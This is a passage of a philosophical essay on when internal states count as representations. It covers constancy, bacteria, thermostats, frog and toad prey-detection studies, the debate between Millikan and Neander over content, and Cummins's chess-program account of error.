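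In support, de Souza Filho cites a remark by Shea that such a dispute is only about a label. Shea was defending his own theory, on which content arises when several properties occur together, including a robust outcome, a history that stabilised it, and internal states that correlate with the world. He imagined a critic who agreed that these properties form a real cluster that explains behaviour, but refused to call anything in it a representation. Shea said that this critic had conceded everything Shea needed. But Shea denies that the bacterium belongs to the cluster, because it responds to only one kind of input and so its outcome is not robust. His remark therefore doesn't support the view that the bacterium has representations. He agrees with Burge about the bacterium, but doesn't accept that explanations in terms of function always make representation redundant.

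De Souza Filho reaches a conclusion close to Shea's. He thinks Burge's objection is good once we add that the state in a paramecium or a bacterium depends on one very specific stimulus. When a state only passes on a single stimulus, it is hard to see what we gain by saying it represents something further away.

### Several ways of detecting one thing

In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Jerry Fodor tried to draw a line between creatures that have representations and those that don't. Some properties, such as light intensity, figure in scientific laws that could connect them directly to what an organism does. There are no laws about crumpled shirts, yet people can pick them out from a pile of laundry. Fodor thought that a creature could respond selectively to a property like being a crumpled shirt only by representing it. Paramecia respond only to properties that do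 figure in such laws, so they don't need representations.

But light from the shirt has to reach the eye before anyone can recognise the shirt, and the eye responds to light by law. If Fodor is right about how recognition works, we could in principle explain it by listing the lawful properties involved, without mentioning crumpled shirts. It is also hard to tell which creatures pass his test. A dog that always lies down on crumpled shirts may be responding to crumpled shirts or only to a certain smell and softness. To decide, we would already need to know whether the dog represents shirts, which the test was supposed to establish.

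Dretske suggested looking for several routes to the same target. Suppose an animal enters the same state when it smells a fox and when it sees one. The state can occur without the smell, when the wind is blowing the wrong way, and without the visible shape, in the dark. The fox is what these occasions have in common. A sceptic could still say that the state is only about the smell *or* the shape. Dretske answered that if the animal can keep learning new signs of foxes, such as other animals' alarm calls, no fixed list of signs will stay correct for long, but they will all still be signs of foxes. The magnetic bacterium has one route to oxygen-poor water and cannot learn another.

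Bennett reaches a similar requirement from his thermostat example. His "unity condition" is that a single goal must explain some class of a system's inputs and outputs, and that no single mechanical generalisation may cover that same class. An animal that runs, digs, climbs or keeps still to get food, depending on what it sees, smells and hears, satisfies this condition. If we know its goal, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't predict which muscles it will use. If a single mechanism did explain all this behaviour, the animal would fail the condition even if nobody had found that mechanism.

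Bennett applies the condition to a chameleon flicking out its tongue at a fly. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to know how to get it. But if we found one simple mechanism that linked the position of the fly to the direction of the tongue, he expects that we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop describing it that way. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal might have only one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that he sees no strong reason to credit the animal with wants if one kind of movement always follows one kind of stimulus. But if the movement follows many different kinds of clue, the animal passes, because varied inputs are enough.

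Bennett says that how many mechanisms are enough is a matter of degree, and that a creature with only a few may deserve only a lukewarm verdict. For Shea, two kinds of input can be enough. A plant that closes its flowers at night in response to falling temperature alone represents nothing, but if it also responds to failing light, it has two ways of detecting evening and may well represent the time of day. A bare thermostat also fails on his view. A thermostat with a sunlight sensor as well as a heat sensor, and an air vent as well as a radiator valve, can have representations, though Shea admits that saying so adds little or nothing to our understanding of it.

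### A hawk and a moth

Burge's own view is that a sensory state represents something only if it involves a constancy mechanism, like the one that makes a half-shaded coffee cup look grey all over. Organisms without such a mechanism, he holds, merely register information. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte replied that a teleosemantic theory can avoid Burge's objection. As de Souza Filho describes it, Schulte does this by adding a constancy requirement to the theory. In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), Schulte also uses constancy to help explain why perception represents objects rather than light waves or images on the retina.

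Size constancy illustrates the requirement. The angle an object takes up in an animal's view, in radians, is roughly its width divided by its distance. A hawk with a 1-metre wingspan takes up 0.1 radians at 10 metres, and so does a moth with a 5-centimetre wingspan at half a metre. At 20 metres, the hawk takes up only 0.05 radians.

Now take two invented animals. The simple one runs for cover whenever something overhead takes up at least 0.1 radians. It will run from the moth and ignore the hawk at 20 metres. The other animal combines the angle with the distance:

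width ≈ angle × distance.

For the hawk this gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre at the nearer distance and 0.05 × 20 = 1 metre at the farther one. For the moth it gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres. If the animal runs from anything wider than half a metre, it will run from the hawk both times and ignore the moth. Its internal state is the same at both distances, although the hawk's image is half as wide at the farther one.

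De Souza Filho claims that saying an animal like this represents what is overhead lets us do three things. We can generalise over all the occasions on which it ran from a hawk, though the image on its retina differed each time. We can predict that it will run from a hawk at 15 metres, even if nobody has seen it do so at that distance. And we can say what it would have done yesterday if the hawk had been farther away. He allows that ordinary causal laws also support predictions and claims about what would have happened, such as that an apple would have fallen if we had let it go. But he thinks that a causal explanation of the animal's behaviour covers far fewer cases, because it applies only to those with the same stimulus.

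This last claim is too strong. The simple animal's rule, that it runs from anything taking up 0.1 radians, already covers any number of hawks, moths and falling leaves. There is also a rule of this sort for the animal with size constancy. Suppose that it judges distance by how far its eyes turn inward to look at something. If its eyes are 5 centimetres apart, the angle between its two lines of sight is about 0.05 divided by the distance. We can then replace the distance in the formula and get

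width ≈ 0.05 × (angle of the object ÷ angle between the lines of sight).

The animal therefore runs whenever the first angle is more than ten times the second. For the hawk the ratio is 20 at both distances, and for the moth it is 1. This rule describes only the animal's eyes, yet we can use it to generalise, predict and work out what would have happened just as well as we could with a rule that mentions hawks or widths. De Souza Filho says that merely joining separate causal explanations together misses what they have in common, but this formula is a single rule, not a list of separate explanations.

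Still, the rule doesn't explain why that ratio should matter to the animal. The obvious explanation is that the ratio corresponds to the width of the object overhead, and wide objects overhead tend to be predators. Few animals would rely on the angle of their eyes alone. If this one also used the way nearby objects shift against the background when it moves its head, we would need a second formula, and another for each further cue. The more formulas we need, the more we gain by simply saying that the animal responds to size.

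So constancy gives us a reason to mention the outside object, and a stronger one when the animal has more clues to combine, but it does not force us to use the word "represents". Someone who follows Burge's argument about bacteria could say only that the state has the function of tracking size. De Souza Filho would have to repeat his reply that a theory of representation may consist of exactly this kind of fact.

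One advantage of constancy over a collection of separate routes is that it justifies predictions about new cases. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. This gives us a true generalisation about Joe, but no reason to expect him to hate the next city of that kind. Similarly, an animal might by chance have separate reactions to hawks at 10 metres and at 20, and we could not infer how it would react to one at 15. A constancy mechanism rules out such a coincidence because one process produces the whole range of responses. Bennett thinks that evolution or learning can rule it out too, so constancy is not the only way to justify the prediction.

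Constancy and the unity condition can also conflict. Bennett counts inputs as one kind if they differ only in the values of a few quantities. The animal that compares two angles seems to be like his chameleon, with one mechanism and a few adjustable settings, so it would have constancy but fail the unity condition. An animal that recognised foxes by smell or by sight might meet the unity condition without having constancy. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls a core part of Schulte's solution just a restrictive version of Dretske's. If that is right, anyone who prefers constancy needs to explain why several unrelated routes to a target are not good enough.

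De Souza Filho's test excludes the paramecium, the magnetic bacterium and the hormone, and admits vervet monkeys, which give the eagle call when the eagle is at many different distances and angles. He says that only concentrated blood triggers the hormone's release, but a large fall in blood volume does too. The hormone still lacks constancy, because low volume is a different problem rather than another sign of concentrated blood.

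His argument for honeybees is weaker. He points out that a bee can still treat a flower as a source of nectar after its colour or shape has changed. But constancy means responding the same way to an unchanged object in different light or from a different angle. A bee that recognised a yellow flower as yellow in both sun and shade would be better evidence.

### A device with constancy

Suppose a gardener protects a pond from herons with a device made of a camera, a laser that measures distance, and a water jet. The device multiplies the angle an object takes up in the picture by the object's distance, stores the result, and sprays anything wider than half a metre. The stored number stays much the same as a heron walks closer, though the heron's image grows, so the device has a constancy mechanism. It also uses the number as a proxy for the object's size and acts on it to keep the pond clear.

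This device passes de Souza Filho's two conditions as he words them, because he states them for any "system" and a gardener's purpose can supply the result it pursues. A digital camera that corrects its colours for the lighting also has constancy, but it only stores the corrected colours. It pursues no result, so it fails the other condition. De Souza Filho requires both conditions because constancy alone cannot explain why any behaviour succeeds.

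A theory like Schulte's requires the result to come from a biological function. The heron device has only the function that its maker gave it, so it would fail unless we extended the theory to designed things. Bennett says his account would still apply to a designed animal, provided the designer gave it each mechanism for getting something so that it would get that thing. But he would probably reject the heron device, as he does the thermostat, because a single formula covers everything it does. A computer-guided missile can reach its target in many circumstances and has complicated internal workings, and Shea thinks that in practice we may hardly be able to explain its behaviour without mentioning representations.

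The heron device is awkward for anyone who adopted constancy to exclude trivial cases, because it is a thermostat with one more sensor and a multiplication. Someone who found the thermostat too simple to have states that are about anything may doubt that multiplying two numbers changes that.

### Concepts, or degrees

Fred Adams sets a much stricter standard. His 2018 paper *Cognition Wars* attacks the biogenic approach, which starts from what cognition does for living things in general and looks for it in bacteria and plants as well as people. As Sims reports in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Adams holds that cognition requires states with the kind of content that concepts have. He says bacteria and plants take in information and adjust to it, but none of their internal states has content about the outside world that could be true or false.

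Adams illustrates the difference with a warm room. A rise in the temperature of the air is a rise in the average energy of its molecules, so someone who senses one also senses the other. But a person can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Thoughts can distinguish things that the senses cannot, and Adams believes meaning starts with such thoughts. This standard excludes much more than bacteria. An animal that sees a hawk as the same size at different distances has constancy, but for Adams its state could still be merely sensory. If the robin has no concept of a worm, its state isn't meaningful either.

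Sims agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, but denies that it has to be of this demanding kind. He first argues from what cognitive scientists study. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running in a way that keeps it steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land. Research on problems like this is an established part of cognitive science, and much of it makes no use of concepts, so Adams was wrong about what people in the field mean by cognition. This argument counts against the part of Adams's case that appeals to scientific usage, but it doesn't show that the fielder's way of running is about the ball. Scientists may study something because it helps explain cognition, not because it is an instance of cognition.

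Sims's second argument is that intentionality comes in degrees. Beliefs are at the strong end, since someone can have them when their object is absent and they need not lead to action. A person may believe for years that black widow spiders are poisonous before meeting one. States of a whole organism that are directed at something and always lead it to act are at the weak end. Sims says their content concerns what is about to happen and what to do about it.

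Sims's best example is wild yeast. Some strains prefer glucose, but when the glucose level around them begins to fall, they start making what they need to digest another sugar, galactose. Making it takes a lot of energy. Sims suggests that the yeast's state means roughly that there will soon be no glucose and that it should start preparing now. If the glucose dipped slightly in surroundings where it was otherwise plentiful, the yeast would prepare unnecessarily, and Sims counts this as misrepresentation.

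Sims requires the organism to give up some stability now for more stability later, which excludes a simple loop that corrects a deviation after it has occurred. The antidiuretic hormone seems to fail this test, since it only restores the blood to its usual concentration. Sims leaves it to experiments to determine how many living things pass. Another of his examples, the gut bacterium *E. coli*, is harder to fit to the rule. It tumbles less often when heading towards more glucose, which keeps it on course, but it is not obvious what it gives up in doing so.

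Burge's objection applies almost unchanged to the yeast. We can say that falling glucose triggers the preparation, and that natural selection favoured this response because glucose usually runs out once it starts falling. Sims would answer that the yeast is responding to future conditions as well as present ones. But the yeast relies on a single present sign of what is coming, just as the magnetic bacterium relies on a single magnetic field to detect oxygen-poor water, and neither Shea nor de Souza Filho would accept a single sign as enough.

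Looking ahead does not separate living things from thermostats either. Shea's improved thermostat uses its sunlight sensor to allow for warmth that has not yet reached the room. Sims could exclude it on the ground that it is not trying to keep itself in existence, whereas the yeast's preparations help keep the yeast alive. The thermostat would then fail because it has nothing of its own at stake, however well it anticipated the warmth.

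## How finely must behaviour pick out its target?

A frog has something at stake when it acts, because it will starve if it catches too few insects. When it sees a fly, it snaps and swallows, which is appropriate behaviour by almost any standard. But the fly is also a piece of food, a small dark moving thing, and the source of a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina. The snap suits the target under all four descriptions. If a state in the frog's brain gets its meaning from the behaviour it produces, it is hard to see which description gives the state's content.

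Philosophers call this problem the indeterminacy of content. PhilPapers' overview of *teleological accounts of mental content* treats it as the main objection to theories that derive content from biological function. The problem remains even when an animal hunts very successfully. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a set of dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target a degree or two across (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree) moves in a particular direction through the right part of the insect's view. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. This success doesn't tell us whether the neurons are about prey, flying insects or small moving dots, since a successful chase normally involves all three.

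### A fly on a photograph

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. Earlier researchers had tested the eye mainly with spots of light. Lettvin's group wanted to use geometrical shapes and objects that matter to a frog, such as those it would eat or flee from. The frog lay still, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the experimenters moved objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside.

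They found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to sharp edges, to small dark objects with a curved outline, to moving edges and to dimming. The second kind became famous because the researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Such a fibre responded when an object 3 degrees across or smaller passed through its part of the frog's view. It did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide that came in edge first, but it did if the square came in corner first. Jerky movement excited it more than smooth movement.

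In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The fibre therefore responds only when something small moves against its background, and in a meadow that is very often an insect.

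The object on the photograph was only the size of a fly, though, and the whole frog does no better at telling the two apart. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. They recorded from motionless frogs, so they didn't show that these fibres make a frog snap. They inferred the connection from the similarity between what excites the fibres and what frogs chase.

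### Worms and antiworms

Jörg-Peter Ewert and his co-workers measured both behaviour and nerve cells in the common toad. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, report moving a black square 2.5 millimetres wide horizontally past each toad, 7 centimetres from its eye, against a white background. They then made the square two, four, eight and ten times as long, either in the direction of movement ("worm-like") or across it ("antiworm-like"). A toad turns towards prey before catching it, so they counted the turns per minute in 20 toads.

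The toads preferred the worm-like strips, and the taller a crosswise strip was, the less often they turned towards it. A crosswise strip is a lengthwise one turned through 90 degrees, so the toads were responding to the strip's orientation relative to its movement. The preference held when speed, direction and distance changed. In *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, Wang and Ewert (1992) selected toads that turned between 20 and 40 times in the first minute towards a worm-like strip 30 millimetres long and 2.5 millimetres high.

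Ewert and colleagues measured the preference with the formula

*D* = (*W* − *A*) ÷ (*W* + *A*),

where *W* is the response to a strip moving lengthwise and *A* the response to the same strip moving crosswise. If a toad turned 30 times towards the first and twice towards the second, to take invented numbers, *D* would be 28 ÷ 32, or about 0.88. A toad that ignored crosswise strips completely would score 1, and one with no preference would score 0.

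They then looked for nerve cells whose firing followed the same curves. The best match came from cells called T5(2) in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. Their firing correlated at 0.9 with the toads' turning for both kinds of strip. The three classes of retinal cell correlated as well for lengthwise strips, but only at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for crosswise strips. No cell in the study responded only to worm-like strips.

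Later recordings from freely moving toads connect the T5(2) cells more closely with behaviour. In his summary, *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert reports that the firing of one such cell rose sharply just before the toad turned towards a worm-like strip. When the strip moved crosswise, the cell produced only one or two impulses and the toad froze. After the experimenters damaged the pretectal thalamus, which inhibits the tectum, the cells lost their selectivity and the toads treated every moving object as prey. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey when none was there. T5(2) firing is therefore a good candidate for the internal state whose content is in dispute.

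A toad can distinguish a lengthwise strip from a crosswise one, but it will hunt a piece of black cardboard as it would a worm. Caterpillars, woodlice, beetles and millipedes also fit the pattern it hunts.

However, a toad can respond equally to two things and still be able to tell them apart. Wang and Ewert showed toads the same dummy repeatedly until they turned towards it fewer than three times a minute, which usually took 40 to 60 minutes, and then replaced it with another. A small black triangle and one twice as long and twice as high had drawn about the same response in the first minute. But toads that had stopped responding to the small triangle started again when the big one appeared, whereas toads that had stopped responding to the big one almost entirely ignored the small one. Wang and Ewert attribute this ability to tell the sizes apart to a different pathway from the one that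 sorts prey from non-prey, so the T5(2) state may be coarser than the toad's vision as a whole.

These experiments also suggest that the state does not represent the pattern on the retina. In freely moving toads, the retinal cells respond to an object's angular size, but the tectal cells respond to its actual size, as do the toads when they catch prey. This is the kind of size constancy that de Souza Filho requires.

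The toad's aim is harder to interpret. When a black strip moves lengthwise over a white background, the toad snaps at the front end, but when the strip is white and the background black, it snaps at the back end and usually misses. Ewert points out that in both cases it snaps where the scene gets darker. The second snap fails as an attempt to catch prey but is accurate as a response to dimming.

### Food, or something that moves like food

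Millikan holds that the state means food. The consumer is whatever makes the toad snap and swallow. Snapping helped ancestral toads survive only when the small, dark, moving object they caught was nourishing. The consumer therefore needs the object to be food, however badly the toad's eyes detect it. A toad that ignores a motionless worm misses food, but that doesn't change what the state means when it does occur.

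The usual objection is that this credits the toad with representing something it cannot detect. It is also unclear why the content should be just food, since the snap benefits the toad only if the food isn't poisonous, isn't on a fisherman's hook and isn't too heavy to lift.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, offers a way to stop the list growing. He agrees with Millikan that the consumer determines the content, and he uses the success pattern, with the consumer's biological purpose as the result. But he adds that this purpose can be more specific than survival. The heart's own function is to pump blood. Circulating oxygen is a further function, so the heart has still done its job if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach means the water does no good. If the toad has a hunger whose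 job is to get food into its stomach, its state represents just the presence of food it can catch, and can be true even if the toad is too ill to digest the meal.

However, the same reasoning can undermine the verdict that the state means food. Suppose the toad has no hunger separate from its snapping, only a mechanism that flicks out the tongue. That mechanism's most immediate function is arguably to get a small object into the mouth. A pellet would satisfy that function, just as pumping satisfies the heart's function whatever is in the blood. The state's meaning then depends on how the toad's motivation works. Ewert reports that toads respond much less readily to prey in the mating season, which suggests that snapping involves more than a fixed link between eye and tongue, though not necessarily a desire for food.

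Neander holds that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The toad's visual system can respond to an object's size, shape and movement, because these affect the light that reaches the eye. It can't respond to nutritional value, which doesn't affect the light, so selection can't have given it the function of doing so. This holds even though selection favoured toads with this visual system because the things they responded to were usually nutritious. On this view, the T5(2) state means roughly that something with a worm-like shape and movement is there.

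The pattern on the retina also causes the cells to fire, so Neander has to explain why it isn't the content. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent information-based theories often place content at the wrong distance from the animal. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the retinal pattern because the toad thereby responded to the object, and not the other way round. Millikan's supporters can try to extend this answer by saying that selection favoured responding to the object because the toad thereby responded to food. Neander would reject this step, since a worm's food value doesn't affect the toad until the toad has swallowed the worm.

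She also appeals to scientific practice. Ewert explains how toads recognise prey in terms of length along and across the direction of movement, and nutrition plays no part in his account of the visual processing. This is good evidence about what the visual system computes. But a biologist also wants to know why turning towards such objects keeps toads alive, and the content Neander proposes explains this only if we add that such objects are usually food where toads live. Millikan includes this fact in the content, while Neander treats it as a fact about the toad's surroundings.

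Their disagreement matters most when we ask whether the toad has made a mistake. On either view, a frog that snaps at a moving pellet wastes its effort, as with the robin and the twig, but Millikan counts its state as false and Neander counts it as true. The two views can also disagree in the opposite direction, as when an experimenter drags a live worm sideways past a toad with a damaged pretectal thalamus and the toad snaps at it.

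| What the toad snaps at | If the state means food | If the state means worm-like shape and movement |
|---|---|---|
| A crawling worm | True | True |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | False | True |
| A live worm moving sideways (damaged toad) | True | False |
| A cardboard strip moving crosswise (damaged toad) | False | False |

In the third case, Neander can say that the damaged toad's visual system has malfunctioned, even though the toad gets a meal. In the second, a healthy toad gets no food, and Millikan can say that its state is false even though its visual system is working normally. She accepts this result because her theory allows a state to be false most of the time.

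### Could selection have chosen between them?

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. Suppose nearly all the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were flies. Then a frog that snapped at flies and one that snapped at small dark moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. The number of flies a frog eats affects its survival, but how we describe them does not. We can describe what was selected in terms of flies, food or moving dots, and Fodor thought nothing in the history made one description the right one.

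Even when two properties always go together, only one of them may explain a result. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that contains balls of different sizes and several layers with holes in them. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, can fall to the bottom. If we shake the toy, green balls collect there because they are small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green one would have stuck.

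Swallowing flies helped the frog because of their food value, and an equally nutritious beetle would have done just as well. The frog snapped at them because of their size and movement, so it would also have snapped at a pellet that matched them in both. Since the fact that they were flies explains neither the benefit nor the snapping, we can reject "fly", the word most people would use first, even though Fodor is right that flies and food went together.

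That leaves food value and visible movement. Explaining why the behaviour was selected requires both, because the frog got food by snapping at small moving things. Fodor is right that this history doesn't determine which of the two is the content, though his charge is too strong if it means that selection never distinguishes between accompanying properties. To choose between food value and movement, we have to say whether content should explain why the behaviour benefits the animal or how the animal recognises its target. Shea notes that disputes in psychology often continue after researchers agree about what an organism responds to and how it behaves, because they still disagree about what it represents.

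### Oedipus and the toad

A state can represent a thing under one description and not under another, even when both descriptions fit. Philosophers call this intensionality, with an "s". For example, Oedipus believed that he was marrying the queen of Thebes, Jocasta. He didn't believe that he was marrying his mother, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. Replacing "the queen" with "his mother" therefore leaves a report of what he did true, but makes a report of what he believed false. Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, speaks of different modes of presentation of the same target.

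Which description Oedipus has in mind affects what he would do in other circumstances, even if nothing he does at the wedding reveals it. If someone had told him the day before that the queen was his mother, he would have called off the wedding. Zipoli Caiani thinks we need to attribute modes of presentation to explain any intelligent behaviour, by which he means behaviour that is aimed at a goal and varies with the circumstances. Someone pouring a drink, for example, takes account of how full the bottle and the glass are but ignores the smell of the liquid. Zipoli Caiani claims only that we need such attributions to tell intelligent from unintelligent behaviour, and leaves open whether anything in the head corresponds to them. His opponents, Hutto and Myin, think an animal can be directed at a target without presenting it in any particular way.

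We can run a similar test on the toad by separating properties that normally go together. The toad hunts cardboard that looks and moves like a worm but has no food value, and it leaves a real worm alone if the worm doesn't move. This shows that look and movement control its response.

Look and movement may control the toad's response without being the content of its internal state. Suppose a man at a railway station recognises his sister by her red coat. He would also wave at a stranger in a similar coat, but he would take her to be his sister, not just someone in a red coat. If the stranger turned round, he would stop waving, apologise and look for his sister elsewhere, which shows that he treats the coat as a sign of his sister. The toad's response to the cardboard strip shows nothing like this, so it doesn't rule out either Millikan's answer or Neander's.

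Some descriptions are even harder to separate. Every flat figure with three straight sides has three corners, so if we trained a pigeon to peck at triangles, no choice of figures could show whether it was pecking at three-sided things or three-cornered ones. We would have to find out how it identified them, for example by covering the corners to see whether it could still recognise them by their sides.

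### Does a frog need a more precise meaning?

Perhaps there is no further fact about what the frog's state means. Dennett has argued that the meanings evolution gives to internal states are no more precise than the functions they rest on. We distinguish "food" from "small moving thing" because the difference matters for human purposes. In an ordinary pond, the distinction makes almost no difference to what the frog does, and the frog has no other use for the state that would give it a more exact meaning.

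A representation must be capable of being wrong, and on this reply a partly indeterminate state still can be. If it is indeterminate whether the state means food, it is also indeterminate whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented anything. But other cases are clearly errors. When electrical stimulation makes a toad hunt with nothing in front of it, there is neither food nor a worm-like object, so the state is false on both views. It is also false on both views when a damaged toad hunts a cardboard strip moving crosswise.

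This indeterminacy is harmless only when nothing important depends on the difference. Oedipus's belief was clearly not indeterminate between marrying the queen and marrying his mother, because the difference explains nearly everything he does when he learns the truth. The reply therefore works for the frog only if frogs have no further behaviour that depends on the difference.

### Learning to refuse pellets

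Suppose a frog swallows several pellets and then starts to leave them alone. It may have learned that they are inedible, which might show that it was after food. But we would first have to rule out habituation, the decline in an animal's response to something it meets repeatedly. Wang and Ewert note that toads quickly stop responding even to real prey if it keeps moving in the same place, and respond again when it moves somewhere else.

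A better experiment would use pellets and insects that a frog could tell apart by a small detail, such as a white spot on the pellets. We would show it both equally often and in the same places. If it came to refuse the pellets but kept taking the insects, the difference would have to come from what happened after it swallowed them. We could then move the white spot to the insects. If the frog refused these at first, then tried one and quickly stopped avoiding the spot, its behaviour would depend on food value, and the spot would only be a sign of that value. If we kept changing the sign and the frog still sought food, each change would be further evidence against a purely visual content.

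Toads can at least learn to be less selective. A toad that regularly gets its food from a person's hand begins to hunt things it would normally leave alone, including large objects like those it would normally flee from. Food connects the old targets with the new ones, which supports Millikan's answer. But when experimenters inactivated a part of the forebrain involved in learning, the toads' original preference for worm-like objects returned. The learning seems to have adjusted the visual system from outside without erasing its original tuning. So we might say that the trained toad as a whole is looking for food, while the tectal cells on their own still respond to a certain shape and movement.

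Even if a frog learned to refuse every pellet, we still wouldn't know exactly what it was looking for. It might be food in general, protein, or whatever relieves its hunger. To narrow this down, we would need to see it choose foods according to what it lacked, for example by passing over its usual insects for something salty when it was short of salt.

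## What kind of mistake must a system be able to make?

A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, or at least wasted its effort. If it then learns to refuse pellets, it has also corrected the mistake. Most of the tests described so far require only that mistakes be possible. Robert Cummins argues that many of them fail to ensure even this, because they derive a state's content from how the system uses it. Other philosophers require that a system also be able to register some of its own errors.

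### The wrong chessboard

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts with error, whereas theories of representation often start by defining content and then struggle to make room for error. He argues that error requires both a target, which is what the representation is meant to match on a particular occasion, and a content, which determines what would match the representation. The two must be able to vary independently, and an error occurs when the target doesn't satisfy the content.

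His main example is a chess program in an endgame. The program plays White, with a king on g6, a bishop on f7 and a knight on e6. Black has only a king, in check on g8. The program stores each position in a table with a cell for every square, and it chooses a move by looking ahead. Black's king will have to move to h8. White then risks stalemate, a draw in which Black has no legal move but is not in check. The program therefore considers moving its own king to f5, so that Black's king can go to h7.

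The program now needs a table for the position after those three moves. Cummins imagines that it instead produces a table for a different position, a stalemate. The last column below shows a simple example, with Black to move.

| Piece | Position now | Position the program needs to represent | Position in the table it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black king | g8 | h7 | h8 |
| White king | g6 | f5 | g6 |
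| White bishop | f7 | f7 | f7 |
| White knight | e6 | e6 | e6 |

In the last column, the bishop covers g8 and the white king covers g7 and h7, so Black's king cannot move. The program rejects the king move that would have avoided stalemate, and the game ends in a draw.

The target was the position after the three moves, because the function of the mechanism that produced the table was to represent that position. Cummins calls such a mechanism an "intender", though he doesn't suppose that it has conscious intentions. The program's design determines which position the table is meant to represent, for instance by storing the table under a variable for the position after the planned moves. The table itself doesn't record this. The same table would have been correct if the program had stored it under a variable for the current position and the pieces really stood that way.

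A representation can't be an error by itself. Pavlov's dog has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the sound of the bell produces a representation of food. That representation is a mistake if the function of the mechanism responsible is to represent the sound the dog is now hearing, but not if its function is to represent what is about to happen.

Cummins also separates error from falsehood, since a true answer can still miss its target. Suppose an exam asks students to choose the best description of a finding about reading. One student answers that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. This is true, but the effect also occurs with nonsense words that people can pronounce, and the best option includes this, so the student has made an error.

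A system can also succeed because it misrepresents something, so its target is not simply whatever it needs to represent in order to succeed. A chess program might win because it misrepresented the result of a move it would otherwise have played. This makes it hard to infer from a single success that the state behind it was correct, which is one reason success semantics has to compare many occasions.

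### Chess or schess?

In *More about Error* and the chapter that follows it, Cummins argues that content cannot depend on use. If the table's meaning were just its role in the program, that meaning would include making the program reject the king move and concede a draw. We could then no longer explain the draw by saying that the table represented the wrong position. We could equally well say that the program was playing another game, which Cummins calls "schess", and had just made a winning move in it. Any evidence that the program had misused its table would be better evidence that we had misinterpreted it.

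One way out is to say that a state's content depends only on its correct uses. We then need to say which uses are correct without relying on what the state means. Cummins argues that Dennett's appeal to rationality fails here because what it is rational for a system to do depends partly on what it can represent.

Millikan appeals to the uses that helped the system's ancestors. Cummins objects that this gets the explanation backwards. A rat's map of a maze helps the rat because the map matches the maze. If matching the maze just meant being helpful, the match couldn't explain why the map helps. A defender of Millikan can answer that history only determines which condition the map has to match. Whether the map matches the maze today is a separate fact, and the match explains why the rat finds its way.

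Cummins also distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its effectiveness. Imagine that a hundred birds fly over a field mouse, of which 95 are crows and five are hawks. A quick system that treats them all as hawks is wrong 95 times, but the mouse survives. A slower system that is wrong only once may get the mouse killed if that one bird is a hawk. Cummins thinks that Millikan can't call the false alarms errors, because selection favoured the whole policy, false alarms included. This is unconvincing, because running from crows never helped a mouse. The benefit of escaping hawks outweighed the wasted effort, and in Millikan's theory the condition that explains the benefit determines what the state means. The theory therefore gives the result Cummins wants, that the mouse's state means something like *hawk* and is usually false.

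Cummins's example of a trout is harder to answer. Light bends as it passes from air into water, so an insect above the surface looks higher to a trout than it is. Suppose the trout's jumping routine allows for this by aiming below the place where the insect appears. If the trout's eyesight then improves so that its visual state matches the insect's real position, the routine still aims low and the trout misses. Cummins says the new state is correct but not adaptive. Millikan would deny that it is correct, because the routine that uses the state still matches it to a lower position.

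Someone could also accept that the chess program never made an error. Mark Perlman comes close to this in *Conceptual Flux*, where he argues that no theory explaining content in natural terms leaves room for misrepresentation. When we think we have found an error, he says, we have given up one concept and adopted another. On this view, a child who calls a fox a cat and is then corrected has changed her concept, and her earlier belief about the fox was not false.

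We then lose a useful way of explaining failure. Cummins imagines someone giving Sherlock Holmes false information about a crime. Holmes reasons perfectly but names the wrong person. We want to say that his reasoning was good but his information was bad, which we can do only if what the information means is separate from what he does with it. The same distinction applies to the program, which may be excellent at choosing moves but poor at keeping track of the pieces.

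### Reading the table another way

Cummins holds that structure, rather than use, gives a representation its content. A representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to, meaning whatever shares its structure. Two things are isomorphic if we can pair their parts one to one so that chosen relations among the parts of one correspond to chosen relations among the parts of the other. On a street map, for example, distances between marks correspond to distances between places in the city.

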